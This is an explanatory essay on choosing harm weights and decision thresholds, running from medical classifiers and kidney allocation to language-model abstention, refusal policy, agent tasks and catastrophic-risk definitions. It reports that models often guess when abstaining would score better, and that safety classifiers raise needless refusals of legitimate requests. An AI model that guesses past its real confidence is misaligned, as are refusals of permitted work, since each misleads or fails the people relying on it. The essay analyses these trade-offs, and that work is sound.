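If the disease stays equally common, a tenfold error in *k* causes a tenfold error in the risk ratio. Such errors are easy to make. Manufacturers of medical devices usually sort harms into severity levels such as "minor", "serious" and "critical", and the article treats each level as ten times as bad as the one below. Two experts who put a missed diagnosis in neighbouring levels would disagree by a factor of ten about how bad it is.

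The 196% figure overstates what a careful choice of cut-off could achieve with a useful test. At a risk ratio of 10, the best cut-off for the least accurate test flags practically everyone, so the comparison is between a badly chosen cut-off and hardly using the test at all. For the most accurate test, the same mistake still nearly doubles the harm. Getting the weight wrong by a factor of two increases the harm by about a tenth in all four cases, which suggests that an interviewer should aim to get the weight right to within a factor of about two and not worry about the second decimal place.

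Few readers of medical papers could check this themselves. The researchers also reviewed 30 recent papers on yes-or-no medical classifiers, and only one paper's evaluation accounted for how serious errors were.

### Seven weights for a kidney

In the United States, the organisation that recovers a kidney from a deceased donor offers it to patients in a fixed order. Some kidneys deteriorate while one patient after another turns them down, and nearly 30% of recovered kidneys are never transplanted. The organisation can save time by offering a kidney out of sequence, but that bypasses patients higher on the list.

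*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* calls a kidney hard to place if no transplant team accepts it in the first 100 offers. A miss leaves such a kidney in the normal sequence and has a harm of 1. A false alarm needlessly takes an easy-to-place kidney out of that sequence. The researchers plot curves for seven weights of a false alarm, but their tables of results use only 0.5, which makes *k* equal to 2. They chose 0.5 themselves and leave eliciting a weight from clinicians and procurement staff to future work.

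The published error rates let us test how much the conclusion depends on the choice of weight. Of 21,574 test kidneys, 7,447 were hard to place. With the cut-off set for a weight of 0.5, the most accurate model made about 1,660 misses and 2,330 false alarms. The table applies all seven weights to these errors and compares the totals with those of two policies that need no model.

| Harm of a false alarm | *k* | Model, cut-off set for 0.5 | Keep every kidney in sequence | Take every kidney out |
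|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1,900 | 7,400 | 1,400 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 2,200 | 7,400 | 3,500 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2,800 | 7,400 | 7,100 |
| 1 | 1 | 4,000 | 7,400 | 14,100 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 6,300 | 7,400 | 28,300 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 11,000 | 7,400 | 56,500 |
| 9 | 0.11 | 22,600 | 7,400 | 127,100 |

The published cut-off does less harm than both simple policies if *k* is between about 0.4 and 7. That range is wide enough that it should reassure anyone whose weight is roughly 2. But someone who thinks bypassing the queue is four times as bad as risking a kidney would do better to leave every kidney in the sequence than to use this cut-off. The model could still help that person with a different cut-off that removes only the kidneys least likely to be accepted.

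The weight also changes what happens to individual kidneys. It sets a cut-off, and a kidney should stay in the sequence if its chance of early acceptance is above it. The researchers' system acts on its own only when the margin of error around that chance lies entirely on one side of the cut-off. For one group of otherwise good kidneys with some scarring, the margin runs from 49% to 71%. At a weight of 0.5 the cut-off is 67%, which is inside the margin, so the system refers these kidneys for review. At a weight of 0.25 the cut-off is 80%, and the system would take them all out of the sequence. At a weight of 2 it is 33%, and they would all stay.

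Reports on a system like this should give the cut-off, both error counts and the total harm for each of several weights. They should also give the total harm, at the same weights, of acting on every case and of acting on none. The weights should rise by multiples, such as 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, because the ratios between them matter rather than the differences. A decision curve shows much of this in one graph.

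It also helps to state the weight at which the recommendation changes. In *How wide to make the net in actuarial tools?*, Wheeler calculates that police analysts should review the 1,000 people with the highest risk scores if a miss is more than 32⅓ times as bad as a false alarm. That threshold is 970 divided by 30, assuming 30 of the 1,000 are true cases and 970 are not. A police chief who doesn't know whether her ratio is 50 or 200 can still say that it is above the threshold, which is enough for this decision. Batches further down the list contain a smaller share of true cases, so each additional batch needs a higher ratio to justify reviewing it.

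### When the operator gives only a range

Suppose the agency's head will say only that a wrongful suspension is between 1 and 7 times as bad as an undetected fraud. If the same cut-off were best at both ends of that range, she could use it. Here the best cut-off differs between the two ends, so she needs another rule for choosing one.

Minimax regret is one such rule. In decision theory, the regret of an option is how much more harm it does than the best option would have done, given the true weight. Regret here is calculated, unlike the feelings that doctors rated in the surveys. The operator works out the largest regret each option could have and picks the option where it is smallest.

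| | Wrongful suspensions | Undetected frauds | Regret if the weight is 1 | Regret if the weight is 7 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off 50% | 1,200 | 2,160 | 0 | 5,700 | 5,700 |
| Cut-off 87.5% | 180 | 3,600 | 420 | 0 | 420 |

She should choose 87.5%. If the weight turns out to be 1, the extra harm from that choice (its regret) is equivalent to 420 frauds a year, while the regret from the other choice could be 5,700. She only needs to check the two ends of the range, because total harm changes at a constant rate as the weight rises, so the largest regret is always at one end. If the agency can also use a cut-off of 71.4%, the regrets for that option are 240 and 180, so its largest regret is the smallest of the three.

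The rule's choice can depend on the unit used to measure regret, a flaw similar to the problem with ordinary averages. Suppose her range is only 1 to 2. Measured in frauds, the largest regret is 600 for the 50% cut-off and 420 for the 87.5% one, so she should choose the higher cut-off. But at a weight of 2, 600 frauds are as bad as 300 suspensions. Measured in suspensions, the largest regrets are 300 and 420, so she should choose the lower one. Expressing each regret as a percentage of the harm done by the best option removes the dependence on the unit. The largest regrets are then 15% for the lower cut-off and 12.5% for the higher, so she should choose the higher one.

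Minimax regret also depends heavily on the ends of the range. An operator who says "1 to 7" but thinks anything below 2 is far-fetched should say "2 to 7", or the far-fetched value may determine the policy. Adding an option to the list can change which of the old ones ranks best, so the list should contain every cut-off the agency would seriously consider.

The agency may not need to choose one cut-off for everybody. Any weight from 1 to 7 leads to the same decision for a claim below 50% or above 87.5%. About 2,460 claims a year fall in between, or 205 a month, and the agency has enough caseworkers to review 300 a month. It can pay the claims below that range, suspend those above it, and have a caseworker review the rest, where the decision depends on the weight.

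## Do the methods work for language models, agents and catastrophic harms?

The agency's fraud software chooses between paying, reviewing and suspending, and its model produces one probability for each claim. A language model can write almost anything, and an agent, which is a language model that also takes actions such as sending emails or editing files, can make even more kinds of mistakes. The methods carry over best when the system still has only a few options, such as answering a question or replying "I don't know".

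### Answering or saying "I don't know"

Suppose the agency adds a chatbot that answers claimants' questions about the rules. A wrong answer could make a claimant miss a deadline. If the chatbot says "I don't know", she has to call the phone line, which is a needless nuisance if the chatbot would have answered correctly.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes writing this kind of trade-off into the tests that developers use to compare models. The test includes an instruction to answer only if the model is more than *t* confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

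If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected score for giving it is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. This is the cost-loss rule, with answering as the action. A wrong answer is a false alarm, which loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points compared with silence, and withholding a right answer is a miss, which forgoes 1 point. Dividing the loss from a miss by the loss from a false alarm gives *k* = (1 − *t*)/*t*, so the usual threshold formula, 1/(1 + *k*), gives *t*.

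Thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The proposal lists 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) If the agency's head thinks one wrong answer is as bad as nine needless "I don't know"s, the chatbot should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right.

Most existing tests have an implied threshold of zero, because a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know". A model that always guesses therefore does best. Nine of the ten popular tests reviewed in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* score answers this way.

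The researchers considered matching the penalty to real harms but judged it impractical, because harms depend on the problem, the application and the users. They would accept arbitrary or even random thresholds as long as the instructions state them. Arbitrary thresholds make sense for a test that compares models for every possible use. An operator has one application and one group of users, so she can choose a penalty that fits them, starting from her answer to the ratio question.

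In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) describe an equivalent version in which a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" *t*. They prefer it because the incentive is easier to understand. It would also make a good interview question: "If a right answer is worth 100 points and a wrong one is worth nothing, how many points is 'I don't know' worth?" A reply of 90 means a threshold of 90%.

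### Do models act on the penalty?

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested four models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The models said "I don't know" more often when the stated threshold was higher. The table shows the average score per question when a wrong answer loses one point. In the last column, the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent.

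| Model | Scoring not stated | Scoring stated | Scoring stated, with double check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Telling the models how they would be scored helped every model, and the double check helped further. But without the double check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. All four now have successors, which may behave differently.

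Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found even less response in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* They told models about penalties from 0.1 to 100 points, and the models almost never abstained, even at 100 points, where the rule requires about 99% confidence to answer. Explicitly telling the models to use their own confidence when deciding made hardly any difference. The two studies used different models, questions and wording, and it isn't clear which of these explains the gap.

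The models in the second study also gave a confidence level for each answer, so Wang and colleagues applied the cost-loss rule to the answers afterwards. They kept an answer if its confidence level reached the threshold and otherwise counted it as "I don't know". On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this improved the scores of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more. On a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty, GPT-5-mini's score rose from −0.54 to −0.09.

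Wang and colleagues' figures for this exam only partly support their conclusion that models can often estimate their uncertainty accurately but don't act on it. All ten models still scored below zero with the outside rule, which is worse than never answering. Their stated confidence also differed from their accuracy by 47 to 85 percentage points on average. As *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out, a scoring rule gives a model an incentive, but it doesn't ensure that the model can accurately estimate its chance of being right. To make a threshold hold, an operator should check the model's confidence against its accuracy on her own users' questions, then have software enforce the threshold.

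Training can help too. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes training a separate model for each penalty, which fixes the weight before the operator has any say. An earlier attempt to train one model to follow any stated threshold failed, probably because the training method rescales the scores, according to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026). The method collects several answers to each question, subtracts the average score from each answer's score and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose half the answers are wrong and half are "I don't know". The scores are −1 and 0 with a penalty of 1, and −9 and 0 with a penalty of 9. After rescaling, both pairs become −1 and +1, so the size of the penalty has no effect on what the model learns from these answers.

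He and his colleagues left out the division. To stop the largest penalties from dominating, they multiplied all the scores for a given threshold by the same factor, which doesn't affect when answering is worthwhile. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions their smaller model declined to answer rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. The model met every target on two sets of maths problems, but on a set of obscure factual questions it fell short by an average of 38 percentage points.

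An accuracy target also differs from a threshold, as do the Red Cross limits on acting in vain. If the agency's chatbot gives 90 answers that each have a 95% chance of being right and ten that each have a 45% chance, it meets a 90% target on average, but under a 90% threshold it would have withheld the ten doubtful answers.

Coarse confidence scores can also make different thresholds equivalent. He and colleagues observed that a model trained to report its confidence used only steps of 0.1. For that model, thresholds of 91% and 99% have the same effect, because only answers with a stated confidence of 1.0 pass either one. Yet the 91% threshold treats a wrong answer as about 10 times as bad as a needless "I don't know", and the 99% threshold treats it as 99 times as bad. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a training method that rewards finer distinctions in confidence.

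### Refusing a request

A model can also refuse because the answer might help someone do harm. A false alarm then turns away someone with a legitimate purpose, and a miss helps someone with a harmful one. Suppose people ask the agency's chatbot how the agency checks declared income. Most want to fill in the form correctly, and a few want to cheat. If helping one cheater is as bad as turning away nine honest claimants, the chatbot should refuse only when the chance that the person is a cheater is above 10%.

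The harm of a miss is only the extra harm that the answer makes possible. If a public leaflet already explains the checks, a cheat gains little from the chatbot, so the threshold should be much higher.

Anthropic comes close to stating thresholds in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. The company asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message. Claude should decline some tasks even if only one sender in a thousand, or one in a million, could use the answer to harm others. Other tasks are fine even if most senders mean harm, because the possible harm is small or the benefits are large.

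Declining a request when one in a thousand senders means harm implies that a miss is at least 999 times as bad as a needless refusal, and declining at one in a million implies at least 999,999 times. Helping when most senders mean harm implies that a miss is less bad than a needless refusal. Anthropic offers these cases as illustrations and did not elicit the weights from anyone. But they show why the operator of a general-purpose model would need a separate refusal weight for each broad type of request.

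Published error rates can show how large a weight has to be before a filter is worthwhile. In early 2025, Anthropic reported that classifiers screening a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content cut the success rate of a set of artificial attacks from 86% to 4.4% and raised refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points. Suppose ten requests in every million are attacks like these, and all the extra refusals are needless. The filter then stops about eight attacks and causes 3,800 needless refusals, so it is worthwhile if a successful attack is more than about 470 times as bad as a needless refusal. If 1,000 requests in every million are attacks, the threshold drops to about 5 times. For help with a weapon that could kill many people, almost anyone would give a weight above both thresholds, so the company doesn't need to settle on an exact weight.

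The probability is usually harder to obtain than the weight. A company rarely learns what people did with an answer, so if it estimates that each sender in a group has a 10% chance of meaning harm, it can't easily check whether 10% of them did.

### Open-ended work and long tasks

Wrong answers differ in how much harm they do, though so far they have all counted as one kind of harm. Kalai and colleagues note that making up the meaning of an acronym is less harmful than making up the capacity limit of a lift. For the chatbot, an interviewer could list a few errors, such as a wrong deadline, a wrong amount and a wrong office, and use swing weighting as before.

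A longer piece of writing has no obvious probability of being right. A four-page letter may contain one false sentence out of sixty, and the harm depends on which sentence it is. The problem is worse for agents. An agent that tidies a claimant's file could merge, rename or delete any record in it, and nobody has thousands of past cases of the same action to check a forecast against. The operator can group actions into types, such as changing a payment, contacting someone outside the agency or deleting a record. She can then weight each type and use test runs to estimate how often actions of that type go wrong. The estimates will be rough, because each group mixes easy cases with hard ones.

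The harm of a step can also depend on the steps around it. Deleting a backup, for example, is harmless unless the agent has already damaged the original. Even when every step carries the same risk, a rule applied to each step separately can fail.

Suppose an agent needs 20 steps to move a claimant's file to a new system. Each step has a 1% chance of a mistake that ends the job and does 10 units of harm. Finishing is worth 1 unit, and stopping early is worth 0. Each step looks worthwhile on its own, because its expected harm is only 0.1 and finishing is worth 1. But the chance of a mistake somewhere in the 20 steps is 18%, so the whole job has an expected harm of 1.8 and an expected gain of 0.8, and the agent shouldn't start.

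If the agent starts anyway and gets to the last nine steps, it should carry on, because their expected harm is 0.86 and the expected gain is 0.91. A step can therefore be a mistake at the start of the job but the right choice near the end, even if its risk and the weights haven't changed. If stopping halfway leaves the claimant in neither system, the operator also has to give that outcome a weight.

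Weighting the outcomes of whole jobs is therefore better. The interviewer could show the agency's head how many of 1,000 jobs each of two agents finished, abandoned safely or abandoned with damage, and ask which agent she would rather run. Metric elicitation uses the same kind of comparison. Whether managers can make these comparisons reliably for agents is an open question, and rare disasters may not appear in 1,000 jobs.

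### People the operator never sees

A language model's developer is likely to see the problems that refusals cause more clearly than the harm to people who aren't its customers. A customer whose request the model refuses can complain or cancel. But if the developer sells the model to a bank, and an employee there uses it to write a tenant a letter that is wrong, the tenant has no reason to contact the developer. The head of a benefits agency can at least read the file of someone her software harmed.

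Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, try to bring outsiders' experience into the assessment. They combine a public database of AI incidents, in which annotators have recorded the harms, with a ranking of the harms by severity. Different groups can supply different rankings. In their analysis, political and physical harms need the most urgent attention. They avoid numeric weights because numeric scores are often arbitrary, and give the example of curators of another incident database who rated the severity of the same incident differently.

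A ranking could help a regulator decide where to look first, but it can't set a threshold on its own. The method also still treats ranks as numbers. Vei and colleagues check their measure against an older one, the Criticality Index, which averages ranks, and they say that the two are linear transformations of each other when they use the same rankings. Averaging ranks treats every step on the scale as equally large, and the 1-to-5 severity scores in risk registers have the same flaw.

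### Deaths and dollars

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause harm at five levels of severity within five years. The top level, "catastrophic", included harms such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. If those two are equally bad, one death is as bad as losing $100,000. American government agencies value a statistical life at over $10 million, about a hundred times as much.

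The lower levels imply different rates. "Substantial" harm covers 1 to 99 casualties or $1 million to $100 million, which is about $1 million per casualty. "Severe" harm goes up to a million deaths or $10 billion, which is $10,000 per death at the top of the range. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the figures at each level may not be equivalent. They suggest, for instance, that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with 100 million deaths instead of with one million.

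This matters for Saeri and colleagues' main result, that experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if current practices continue. Hurricane Katrina caused more than $100 billion in damage in 2005 but killed fewer than 2,000 people. An expert thinking of financial losses could reasonably give a risk a 10% chance of catastrophe, while another thinking of a million deaths would give the same risk a far lower chance. Saeri and colleagues say that experts may have concentrated on one type of harm.

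Laws and company policies also pair a number of deaths with an amount of money. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, does this to define the catastrophic risks that large AI developers must plan for. New York's RAISE Act did so in the bill that legislators passed in June 2025, which the state later amended. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does so to define the severe harms it is meant to prevent.

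| Definition | People | Money | Implied dollars per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, "catastrophic" | Over 1 million deaths | Over $100 billion | $100,000 |
| SB 53 | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries | Over $1 billion | $20 million |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 bill | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries | At least $1 billion | $10 million |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions | Roughly $100 million |

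The numbers in SB 53 are thresholds, and a risk that crosses either one falls under the law. A lawmaker who thinks that 50 deaths are far worse than losing $1 billion can vote for both thresholds, as long as each harm is bad enough to require a plan. The thresholds therefore don't show that California's lawmakers value a life 200 times as highly as the researchers who wrote the survey.

A real trade-off would also require adding the harms together. An incident that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million worth of property would cross neither of California's thresholds. But if one death were as bad as losing $20 million, the total harm would be equivalent to losing $1.7 billion, well above the property-damage threshold.

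Eliciting a trade-off would require asking lawmakers which of two catastrophes is worse and varying the numbers until their answer changed. This would have to be repeated for several death tolls, because people respond so weakly to large numbers.

### Risk thresholds at AI companies

Aviation and nuclear regulators often set limits on probability instead of weighing harms against each other. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

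Koessler and colleagues proposed similar limits, called risk thresholds, for companies that develop the most advanced AI. A company might decide, for example, that releasing a model must not raise the chance of a cyberattack of a given size by more than a stated number of percentage points. At the time, companies that had set limits mostly used capability thresholds, which are defined by what a model can do, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues found capability thresholds easier to check but less principled, since nobody could tell whether they kept the risk acceptable. They advised companies to define risk thresholds and use them to help set capability thresholds, but to rely mainly on capability thresholds until risk estimates improve. They considered regulators the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is too much.

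Two risk thresholds can together imply a harm weight, although a threshold is not itself a weight. Suppose a company accepts a one in 10,000 chance of 100 deaths and a one in a million chance of 10,000 deaths. The expected number of deaths is 0.01 in both cases, so each death counts the same. If the company accepts only a one in 10 million chance of 10,000 deaths, it is treating each death in the larger disaster as ten times as bad as a death in the smaller one. As with any implied weight, the company may not have intended this.

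For catastrophes, the probability is often a larger source of error than the weight. If credible estimates of the probability run from one in a million to one in a thousand, the expected harm varies by a factor of 1,000 even with a fixed weight. Getting the weight right to within a factor of two, which is good enough for an ordinary classifier, then does little to help decide whether to release the model.

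OpenAI's April 2025 framework still tied safeguards to capability thresholds, called "High" and "Critical", for what a model can do in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. It defined severe harm in terms of deaths and dollars to explain what the safeguards were for, but it didn't give a maximum acceptable probability of causing that harm.

Philadelphia's probation department allowed researchers to publish the ten-to-one ratio its leaders had given. Comparable figures from companies that develop language models are hard to find. Kalai and Nachum work at OpenAI. Kalai and colleagues write that OpenAI specifies only a vague ranking, in which a right answer is better than no answer and no answer is better than a wrong one. A model could follow that ranking whether its confidence threshold for answering was 1% or 99%.
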